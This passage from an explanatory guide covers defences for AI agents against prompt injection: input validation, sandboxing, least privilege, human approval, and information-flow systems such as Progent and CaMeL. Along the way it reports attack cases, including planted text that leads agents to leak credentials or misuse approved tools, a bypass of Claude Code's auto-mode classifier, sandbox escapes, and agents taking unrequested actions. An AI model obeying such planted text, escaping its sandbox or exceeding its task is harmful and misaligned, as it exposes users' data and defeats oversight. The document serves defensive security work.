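| `photo`: kitchen.jpg | Adds the name to the folder's path and opens the result | Works out the canonical path and confirms that it is inside the photo folder |
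| `width`: 800 | Pastes the value into a shell command that resizes the picture | Accepts only a whole number from 100 to 2,000 and starts the resizing program without a shell |
| `caption`: Kitchen with gas hob | Inserts the text into the page as HTML | Stores the text and encodes it whenever the page displays it |

The repaired tool also gives the resizing program the photo's canonical path. On Linux this path begins with a slash, so the program can't parse it as an option, even if the file's name begins with a hyphen.

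The schema can enforce the rules for `listing` and `width`, but the other two need code in the tool and the web page. The caption can still contain almost anything, including apostrophes and code, because the page will display it as text.

If a check fails, the tool should return an error and log the failure. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls could reveal it early.

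### Why allowlists hold up better than blocklists

The letting agency might also want to control which file types the tool accepts. The developer could use an allowlist that permits only JPEG and PNG, the two formats that the agency's cameras and phones produce. If the developer used a blocklist instead, they would have to try to name every dangerous type. They would probably remember to block programs, but could easily forget SVG, a picture format that can contain scripts.

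Developers can write an allowlist by knowing only what the tool needs, without having to identify every dangerous value as a complete blocklist requires. Omissions from an allowlist are also easier to notice. If a developer leaves out a needed photo format, uploads fail and users complain, whereas a gap in a blocklist causes no trouble until an attacker finds it.

The problem is worse for filters that search the prompt for suspicious phrases. David C warns against relying on them because there are endless ways to reword an attack, and a model may understand all of them.

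An allowlist can still fail if an entry permits too much, as happened with Copilot's approved image sites and with agents' lists of approved programs. Each entry should be as narrow as the task allows, for example permitting one operation instead of a whole program.

### Valid calls that do harm

Planted text could still lead the letting agency's assistant to add a picture of a different kitchen to listing 4071 with the caption "No longer available". The repaired tool would accept the call because the listing exists, the photo is in the right folder, the width is in range and the caption is plain text. The owner might lose a tenant as a result.

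Code can catch some wrong calls if the relevant rule is built into the application. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a real chatbot that looked up orders by number without checking who had placed them. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, so an outsider could obtain other customers' email addresses and delivery details. A format check would have accepted every request. The shop needed to require a login and limit customers' searches to their own orders. The flaw is a conventional one, missing authorization (CWE-862), to which Singh and colleagues map the wider risk of agents with too much freedom.

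Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, argues in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* that an agent can do serious harm through approved tools without exceeding its permissions. Park calls this pattern "return-to-tool". In one scenario, a support ticket leads an agent to copy authentication tokens from a company's database into a public comment thread. In another, the agent encrypts every customer's email address with the database's own functions, using a key only the attacker has. Nothing in the ticket looks like an attack on software, and the logs show the agent using its normal tools.

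Trend Micro sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that their existing defences are inadequate. One of the article's main examples also depends on an ordinary flaw that a patch would have closed, although Park describes return-to-tool as unpatchable. A packaged MCP server for the PostgreSQL database was supposed to be read-only, but someone had published a way around the restriction more than a year earlier. Users had downloaded the package over 100,000 times before it disappeared from Docker Hub, a site for sharing software, shortly after Trend Micro reported the flaw in January 2026.

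The attack through GitHub's MCP server also used tools that worked as designed, and stricter checks on the format of their arguments would not have prevented it.

Validation can establish that a number is in range, that a file is in the right folder or that an order belongs to the logged-in customer, but not that the user wanted the call. In Park's encryption scenario, the database could have rejected the encrypted text if a rule had required the email column to contain email addresses. The same rule would still let an attacker replace a customer's address with another valid one, because customers also send support tickets asking for that change.

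## Sandboxing

In the letting agency's repaired tool, a separate program resizes each photo. If that program has a bug, a crafted photo could make it run an attacker's code, and no check on the tool's arguments would prevent this. The agency can limit the damage from bugs it doesn't know about by running the program in a sandbox. If the program can open only the photo folder, has no network connection and never receives the database password, the attacker's code can damage photos but not much else.

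### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox can limit which files a program reads and writes, which network addresses it contacts, which other programs it can start or interfere with, and which passwords and keys it can find. These limits depend on each other. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that a compromised agent could send out the user's login keys without network limits, and could alter the system to regain network access without file limits.

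The limits also have to apply to any program the sandboxed program starts. An agent's software can inspect a command before running it, but NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that the software can't monitor or control what the command starts next. The operating system can, because every program depends on it for access to files and the network.

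### Operating-system restrictions, containers and virtual machines

The main kinds of sandbox differ in how they use the kernel, the core part of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. With operating-system restrictions, the program runs directly on the user's machine and the kernel blocks some of its requests. macOS has a built-in system for this, Seatbelt, and Linux developers use tools such as bubblewrap.

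A container gives a program its own file system and list of processes, so the program appears to have a machine to itself. The container still shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let an attacker's code escape. gVisor reduces this risk by adding a layer that intercepts the program's requests before they reach the host's kernel.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An attacker who took over that kernel would still have to break the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host.

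| Kind | Shares the host's kernel | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Yes | Each operating system needs its own version |
| Container | Yes | Can't run Mac programs |
| Container with gVisor | In part | Security depends on gVisor's own code |
| Virtual machine | No | Slower start and more memory |

In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) compared 14 sandboxes for the company Pillar Security. One container service started in about 90 milliseconds, and a service that uses microVMs (small virtual machines) took about 150. That difference would be negligible for an agent that waits seconds for each reply from a model.

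The overhead can be higher on a personal computer. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland write in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that they rejected virtual machines for Cursor on macOS because of the start-up delay and memory use. They chose Seatbelt, although it has been deprecated since 2016.

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because it didn't expect users to judge whether a shell command was safe. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program to the host and left only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, which means the virtual machine would no longer limit the damage from a flaw in one of them.

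Sandboxes can save users time because agents need fewer approvals inside them. Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts in Claude Code with sandboxing, and Betts and colleagues report that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often.

### Default isolation in coding agents

The defaults below come from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Zed, Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* and GitHub.

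| Agent | Sandbox on by default | Network access in the sandbox by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | New domains usually need approval |
| Codex on the user's computer | Yes | None |
| Codex in the cloud | Yes | None once the agent starts work |
| Zed | Yes | None |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | No | Allowed |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Yes | GitHub's services and a list of recommended sites |

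A sandbox may cover only part of an agent. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, but the built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. The sandbox would therefore not have contained the flaws in Anthropic's own Git MCP server. To put one boundary around everything, a user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. The firewall around GitHub's cloud agent also doesn't cover MCP servers, and GitHub says the firewall is not a comprehensive security solution.

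Sandboxes often restrict reading files less than writing them. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the project and a few other folders, but by default they can read almost any file on the computer, including those that hold credentials. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes a similar arrangement. Cohen and Fogel's comparison, from February 2026, lists Claude Code as able to read only the project folder. Anthropic's current documentation contradicts this, so anyone relying on the comparison could leave their credentials exposed.

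Codex in the cloud handles secrets more cautiously. It makes them available while installing the software a project needs, then removes them before the agent starts, so text the agent reads can't make it leak them.

In August 2026 Rehberger reported an attack that worked about 80% of the time against Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions in place of the user. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, quotes Rehberger's advice to run unattended coding agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, restrict their outbound network access and monitor them. Home directories, login keys and cloud credentials should stay out of the agents' reach.

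According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with limits on outbound traffic. Claude Code doesn't provide that boundary by default because its sandbox is off. Users who turn the sandbox on still have to block access to the home directory.

### What isolation prevents for each type of flaw

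| Flaw | What isolation can prevent | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Command, argument and template injection | Harm to the rest of the machine | Harm to files inside the sandbox |
| Unsafe deserialization | Harm to the rest of the machine | Theft of secrets the program already holds, if it can send them out |
| Path traversal | Access to files outside the sandbox | Access to sensitive files inside it |
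| SSRF | Requests to internal services | Requests to any service the rules permit |
| SQL injection | Very little, because the tool needs the database | Anything the database account may do |
| Cross-site scripting | Nothing, because the script runs in a user's browser | The whole attack |
| Excess privilege | Use of files and services outside the sandbox | Harmful use of permitted ones |

Claude Code's protection against SSRF is partial. When a command contacts an approved site, a proxy (a relay for network traffic) looks up the site's address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to the same machine or to a cloud metadata service. The proxy still allows approved names that lead to other machines on the company network, since developers often need internal services.

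Codex can block all private addresses only when its network proxy is on, and the proxy is off by default. If a user turns on network access without the proxy, commands can contact any address. OpenAI also says the proxy can't fully prevent a site from switching to a different address after the check. CrewAI's first fix had the same weakness.

No kind of sandbox protects what is already inside it. Cohen and Fogel point out that a virtual machine containing cloud credentials is not meaningfully more secure than a container with the same credentials. If planted text can make the agent use those credentials, the attacker doesn't need to escape the sandbox.

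Anthropic tested a related attack on its own staff in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so little marked it as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, by blocking the outbound request or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

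Network limits also leave a gap, because an agent usually needs to contact some outside services. In Claude Cowork, planted text could lead the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, because the network rules had to allow access to Anthropic's service. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session token issued to Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now treats approval of a domain as permission to use everything that domain offers. Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, so approving a broad site such as GitHub carries the same risk.

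### Weak points at the boundary

An agent must exchange data with the host to be useful, so every sandbox has helpers that move data across the boundary. Semantic Kernel's download function (CVE-2026-25592) was one such helper. The remedy is to prevent the model from calling these helpers and have code on the host check every file path.

Custom sandbox components deserve the closest review. Anthropic found that established components such as gVisor and the hypervisor were dependable, while its own proxy failed. *257 posts tagged “coding-agents”* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox through a flaw in a proxy for software packages.

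Another weakness appears when the sandbox can't start. CrewAI's code tool was meant to run Python in a Docker container. CERT/CC reports that if Docker was unavailable, the tool silently switched to a weaker sandbox within Python. That sandbox relied on a blocklist with a missing entry, so an attacker's code could escape it. A developer who tested the agent with Docker running might never have known about the switch.

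The fix is to fail closed by refusing to run code when the intended isolation is missing. CrewAI's developers first said they were considering this as an option, but later removed the tool and told users to choose an external sandbox. Claude Code still runs commands without a sandbox by default if a required component is missing or the system doesn't support sandboxing, though administrators can set it to exit instead. Cursor 2.0 fell back on a list of approved commands when the chosen model didn't support sandboxing.

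*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's coding agent Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it. The IDEsaster attacks worked similarly, but in the cases described here the agents were sandboxed, and the sandbox did not prevent the harm. Cohen and colleagues group the causes into four kinds and recommend a remedy for each.

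| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The sandbox permits every operation it doesn't name | Deny everything by default |
| Programs outside the sandbox run project settings as code | Require approval when an agent changes those settings, and apply the agent's limits to these programs where possible |
| The agent's software approves commands by name | Judge the whole command, including its arguments and effects |
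| The agent can reach a powerful background service | Block the service unless the task needs it |

OpenAI and Cursor fixed the flaws reported in their products. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their rating because it considered the flaws hard to exploit, and Cohen and colleagues list no fix for either. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Pillar responds that the victim only has to trust a poisoned repository, an everyday risk for people who use these agents. Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of activity, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but the fixes suggest that OpenAI and Cursor also took the findings seriously.

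Several vendors now protect the files that are most dangerous for an agent to change. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from changing its own settings, common editors' settings and the parts of a Git repository that can run code. Codex makes Git's folder read-only, and Zed doesn't even let an agent request permission to write there. NVIDIA recommends that only the user be able to change an agent's configuration files, by editing them by hand. These protections depend on lists of known files, so they could miss a file that another program on the machine trusts.

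Files can also be dangerous before the agent does anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed input from a project before asking whether the user trusted that project. In the most direct case, a downloaded project's settings could run a command at start-up. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

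### Monitoring the host

A sandbox may fail without anyone noticing, so Microsoft advises defenders to monitor the host as well as the model. Filters around the model may detect a suspicious prompt. If an attack gets past them and runs code, the host's security software may record the agent's process starting a command interpreter or a download tool, connecting to an unfamiliar address, or saving a file where the system will run it at the next sign-in. Microsoft recommends comparing the signals from the filters with those from the host.

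These signs are clearer for a hotel-finding agent, which has no reason to open a command interpreter, than for a coding agent, which does so all day. OpenAI (2026) deals with this by reading Codex's logs alongside alerts from the host. An alert shows that a program started, and the logs show what the user asked for, which tools the agent called and who approved the action. Codex doesn't export these logs unless someone turns the feature on.

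Stronger isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Operators also need to search their records from the period before they installed a patch, as Microsoft advises for Semantic Kernel's search filter. That period differs between deployments because operators may install a fix long after its release. Microsoft's sample searches look back only 30 days, so many operators would have to extend them, which requires older records.

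If a search finds suspicious activity, Microsoft advises treating the machine as potentially compromised. The operator should replace every password and token the agent could access, then investigate which data and other systems the machine could reach. A search that finds nothing is evidence against attacks that start unexpected programs, but weaker evidence against data theft through a permitted service. Anthropic notes that such theft appears in the log only as a successful, authorised request.

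## Least privilege and human approval

A sandbox can't distinguish theft from legitimate work if both use a service it permits. Operators can reduce this risk by giving the agent fewer permissions. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, that every program and every user should have only the privileges their job requires. For example, if a program that prints payslips can read salaries but not change them, an attacker who takes it over can reveal salaries but can't raise one.

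### Why agents strain the principle

The payslip program does the same job every month, so an administrator can list its privileges in advance. But an agent might summarise emails in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon. It can't do both tasks unless its permissions cover both, and then it can spend money while reading strangers' messages.

The permissions an agent needs can also change during a task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent only needs to find that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of the user's recent emails to the chat service Slack, so the agent then needs tools for reading mail and posting messages. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Alice's list and the injection both reach the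 agent as text from a tool, and both require tools it didn't need at the start.

Logging the agent in doesn't solve this, because a valid credential may give the agent access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there (OpenAI, *Agent security in the enterprise*, 2026).

### Privileges that follow the author of the text

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading email from strangers should therefore have only tools that the company would give to a stranger.

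Suppose a shop's support staff use an agent to handle tickets. An employee asks the agent to deal with the oldest ticket, which a customer wrote while logged in.

| Tool | Before the agent opens the message | After |
|---|---|---|
| Search help articles | Allowed | Allowed |
| List open tickets | Allowed | Blocked |
| Look up orders | Any customer's | Only the sender's |
| Change a delivery address | Any order | Only the sender's orders |
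| Send a reply | To any customer | Only to the sender |
| Issue a refund | Up to £100 | Blocked |

The last column matches what the customer could do on the shop's own website. If the message contains an injection, the agent may follow it, but the sender gains almost nothing. If the message had come by ordinary email, the shop couldn't be sure who wrote it, so the agent should only be able to search help articles and reply.

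The restrictions must last as long as the message, or anything the model wrote after reading it, remains in the context. If the agent reads messages from two customers in one session, it should keep only the privileges both customers have. Otherwise one customer's message could lead the agent to reveal the other's order.

The rule makes the agent less useful because it can no longer issue a refund after reading the complaint that justifies one. An employee would have to issue the refund.

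### Design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from a similar principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of model, so each of their patterns gives up some flexibility.

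| Pattern | How it limits tool use | What it gives up | What an injection in outside text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never reads the results | Requests the developers didn't foresee | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Choosing the next step from what it finds | Change arguments, such as the body of an email |
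| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide up this way | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model calls tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | Plans that depend on the text | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, which then calls the tools | Changing the program partway through | Corrupt the data the program handles |

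In the dual LLM pattern, the first model can use data from the second without reading it. The second model might find an email address in a document and store it under a label. The first model then calls the email tool with that label as the recipient, and ordinary software fills in the address. CaMeL uses the code-then-execute pattern and also tracks where data came from. Context minimisation, the remaining pattern from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer, which mainly protects against direct injection.

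How much an agent loses by planning ahead depends on its task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would lose little, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. An agent that answers questions from a database would lose more, because it could no longer try another query after seeing that the first one's results didn't answer the question.

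*Twin Agent* (2026) relaxes the separation between the two models. One agent reads tool results and passes short hints to another, which has the privileged tools. A detector blocks any hint that looks like an injection. The paper calls this secure by design, but that is true only if attackers can't find a short injection that evades the detector and still works. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on detectors make this a risky assumption, although those attacks didn't have to fit into a short hint.

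Developers can also divide privileges among a team of agents. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) uses an operating system kernel to enforce the division. Each agent holds capabilities only for the tools and other agents its task requires. These are the tokens Hardy preferred. In the paper's example, a payment needs two agents.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test of a design. It considers whether an agent can

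- process untrustworthy input,
- access sensitive systems or private data, and
- change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these properties in a session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should approve its actions.

An email assistant can normally read mail from untrusted senders, access private data, and write to people outside a trusted list. Its developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or require human approval before it writes to anyone outside that list.

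Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers harmful changes as well as data theft, whereas Willison's own "lethal trifecta" covered only theft. Critics noticed that Meta's diagram labelled an agent without access to sensitive systems or private data as "safe", even if it read untrusted text and could make changes. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" and explained that such an agent shouldn't be able to affect any system that matters. Another objection was that most useful agents need all three properties, so the rule often only shifts the problem to a human reviewer.

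The rule is also coarser than matching privileges to the author. After opening the message, the shop's agent still reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send replies. A literal reading of the rule would therefore require supervision, even though the agent can only send the customer's own data back to the customer. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute.

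### Progent

Progent enforces least privilege by checking every tool call against a policy. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool if the arguments meet certain conditions. For Alice's to-do list, one rule allows Slack messages only to the user's own account, and another lets the agent read only the 20 most recent emails. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message with the reason, so it can continue with the rest of the task.

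A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside text. Companies, developers and users can add permanent rules, and the model can't lift their prohibitions. During the task, the model may propose a new policy based on what the agent has found. Because an injection could influence this proposal, a solver (a program that settles logical questions) compares it with the old policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent automatically accepts a new policy P′ only if

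A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The new policy can't allow any call that the old one blocked. Restricting Slack messages to one recipient meets this condition, but adding a tool for sending email doesn't, so that change needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks. It reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, which has ten agent scenarios. The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

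These tests automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user, so most of the protection came from the narrow policies the model wrote rather than from the approval step. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of policy updates needed a decision. But this test assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

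*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises an earlier version of Progent for depending on correct policies, and warns that a malicious tool result could loosen them. The solver now detects any loosening, but someone still has to refuse it. Progent also can't stop attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs, such as text that persuades an agent to book a different hotel. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks of this kind from AgentDojo.

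### How specific a permission needs to be

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) provides more direct evidence about which permissions work, from a test of four increasingly strict checks on 33 harmful variants of tool calls.

| Check | Harmful variants allowed |
|---|---|
| The tool is on an allowlist | 27 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 |
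| Thorough checks on arguments | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the user's request, plus limits on where confidential data can go | 1 |

The researchers also tested the strictest check with two real models, in 156 attack trials each. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of trials, but the check let it through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. Both models were small and old, and the attacks didn't adapt to the defence, so the results may not predict how a current product would perform. They still show that a check outside the model can stop most attacks even when the model usually follows the injection.

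In simulations, the strictest check lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks from 100% to 98%. The remaining attacks used permitted actions to do harm, such as writing a false report or putting a phishing link in an email the user had asked for. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more argument checking can't prevent these attacks.

### What human reviewers catch and miss

Human approval can catch tool calls that break no rule, because the user knows what they asked for. For example, a user who reads an email before the agent sends it might notice a strange link. Approval only works if the user reads the request and understands it.

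Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent in a test environment. During each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

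The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though most of those are probably harmless, but they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Perhaps they pay more attention to plans because they see fewer of them and understand them better, but they may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

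Auto mode scored better, but it is not a security boundary, as Rehberger's attack on it showed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Reviewers of finished code seem to become less strict too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell. Some reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good, but the paper presents habit under a growing workload as a better explanation.

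Letting users set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than those who reviewed each action individually. The rule writers mostly chose "ask me" instead of "allow" or "never", then approved the harmful actions when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under these rules, a person had approved 133. The agent overreached on its own initiative, so the study doesn't measure how well people recognise prompt injection.

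Users who approve fewer actions may still oversee the agent by interrupting it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

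In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often make users choose between frequent permission requests and an automated reviewer that users can't easily inspect or control.

### Approving a command by its name

To reduce the number of approval requests, many agents let users approve a command permanently. The approval usually covers the program's name, which allows argument injection. The problem is worst with interpreters such as Python, because permission to run one is practically permission to run anything. Anthropic reports that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules of this kind by June 2026, though Claude Code's auto mode ignores them.

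Commands that look harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can run only `find`, which searches for files, and `mv`, which moves them. An injection could lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

Asking users to approve each command may not help if the request shows only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine without showing what the script does. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session.

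Human approval is likely to work better if the agent's software requests it only for actions that its rules neither allow nor forbid, and describes what each action would do. For a refund, the shop's software could show an employee the order, the price paid and the amount to return. It should take these details from the shop's records and the tool call, because instructions injected through the customer's message could control the model's description.

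## Taint tracking and information-flow control

To describe a refund reliably to an employee, the shop's software must distinguish details that came from its own records from those that came from the customer's message. Taint tracking can do this by marking untrusted data where it enters the system and copying the mark to everything derived from it. A later step can then reject marked values. Unlike the scanners that search a tool's code, taint tracking follows real data while the agent runs.

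Taint tracking is a simple form of information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go.

### Labels and the lattice model

Dorothy Denning gave information-flow control a mathematical basis in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies her model to agents by attaching two separate labels to each piece of data.

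An integrity label records how much to trust a value, in the simplest case as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label records who may read it, as public or secret, or as a list of permitted readers. A value can have any combination of the two. A stranger's web page is public and untrusted, while a company's payroll is secret and trusted. An email in which a new patient describes an illness to a clinic is secret and untrusted.

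In a lattice, any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. For integrity, T ⊔ U = U. For lists of readers, the join is the set of people who appear on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both has the label

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

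In general, a result computed from inputs with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ takes the label ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ, so it is at least as restricted as each input. Before a tool runs, the software compares the tool's policy with the labels on the arguments and on the decision to make the call. The decision needs its own label because an attacker who supplies none of the arguments might still persuade the agent to delete a file the user wanted to keep.

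Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. For a tool with serious consequences, the decision and every argument must be trusted. For a tool that sends data out, every recipient must be a permitted reader. If R is the set of recipients and S the set of people who may read the data, the call can go ahead only if

R ⊆ S.

With only the confidentiality policy, an injection can still trigger a call, but it can do less damage because the attacker is unlikely to be among the permitted readers of the data. With only the integrity policy, an agent could send secrets to an outsider, but only if no untrusted text had contributed to the decision, in which case the user probably intended it.

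### How labels spread through an agent

In most conventional programs, a tracker can follow each value exactly. An invoicing program's code, for example, shows that the total depends on the prices and not on the logo. A language model's answer may depend on anything in its context, and nobody can directly determine which parts affected it. The safe assumption is that every output depends on everything the model has read. Once an untrusted web page enters the context, the tracker has to label all later outputs untrusted, including those the page did not affect, a problem called over-tainting.

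Suppose a user asks an assistant to look up a museum's opening hours on its website and email them to Ana. The email tool's policy requires the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but permits an untrusted message body.

| Step | One label for the whole context | Labels on separate values |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | The context is trusted | The context is trusted |
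| The agent fetches the page | The context becomes untrusted | The page goes into an untrusted variable that the planning model can't read |
| The agent finds the hours | The same model reads the page | A second model without tools reads the page and puts the hours in another untrusted variable |
| The agent requests the email | Decision, recipient and body are untrusted | Decision and recipient are trusted, body is untrusted |
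| The software checks the policy | It refuses the email | It sends the email |

With one label, the assistant can never complete this task, even if the page is harmless. Separate labels let the assistant complete it, and an injection on the page can't redirect the email because the model that chose the recipient never read the page. The injection can still change the hours, so Ana might arrive when the museum is closed.

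Confidentiality works the same way. If the email also lists times when the user is free, taken from a calendar that only the user and Ana may read, the body takes the calendar's more restrictive label. The software would then send the email to Ana but refuse to copy it to a mailing list.

### CaMeL

One way to control information flow is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed doing this with two models, but researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in the design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planning model never reads the notes, so they can't change its plan. But the model that reads them could return an attacker's address, and the assistant would then follow the original plan and send the document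 to the attacker.

DeepMind's system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), closes this gap by tracking where the address came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted version of Python.
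2. A custom interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. If a step needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and passes these labels on to any value derived from it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as an ordinary Python function examines the labels and allows or denies the call.

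CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities, though unlike the tokens Hardy preferred they describe data and don't by themselves grant access to anything.

Willison illustrates the policy check with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder. The interpreter treats the address as untrusted because it comes from the email. If the address matches one the user already trusts, the assistant sends the reminder. Otherwise, the assistant can ask the user to approve the message.

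On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within its threat model. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and notes that the threat model excludes attacks that only change text, such as a misleading summary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls the task performance "comparable", which is fair for a loss of seven percentage points, but an operator would also pay for nearly three times as many tokens.

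The design can also improve privacy. The planning model never receives the results of tool calls, so the company that runs it doesn't see the user's email. The quarantined model does a simpler task, so it could be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a security alert and then disconnects the affected computer from the network. A policy requires the incident response team to approve the disconnection. If the plan has no step for getting approval, CaMeL blocks the disconnection only after the agent has finished the whole investigation.

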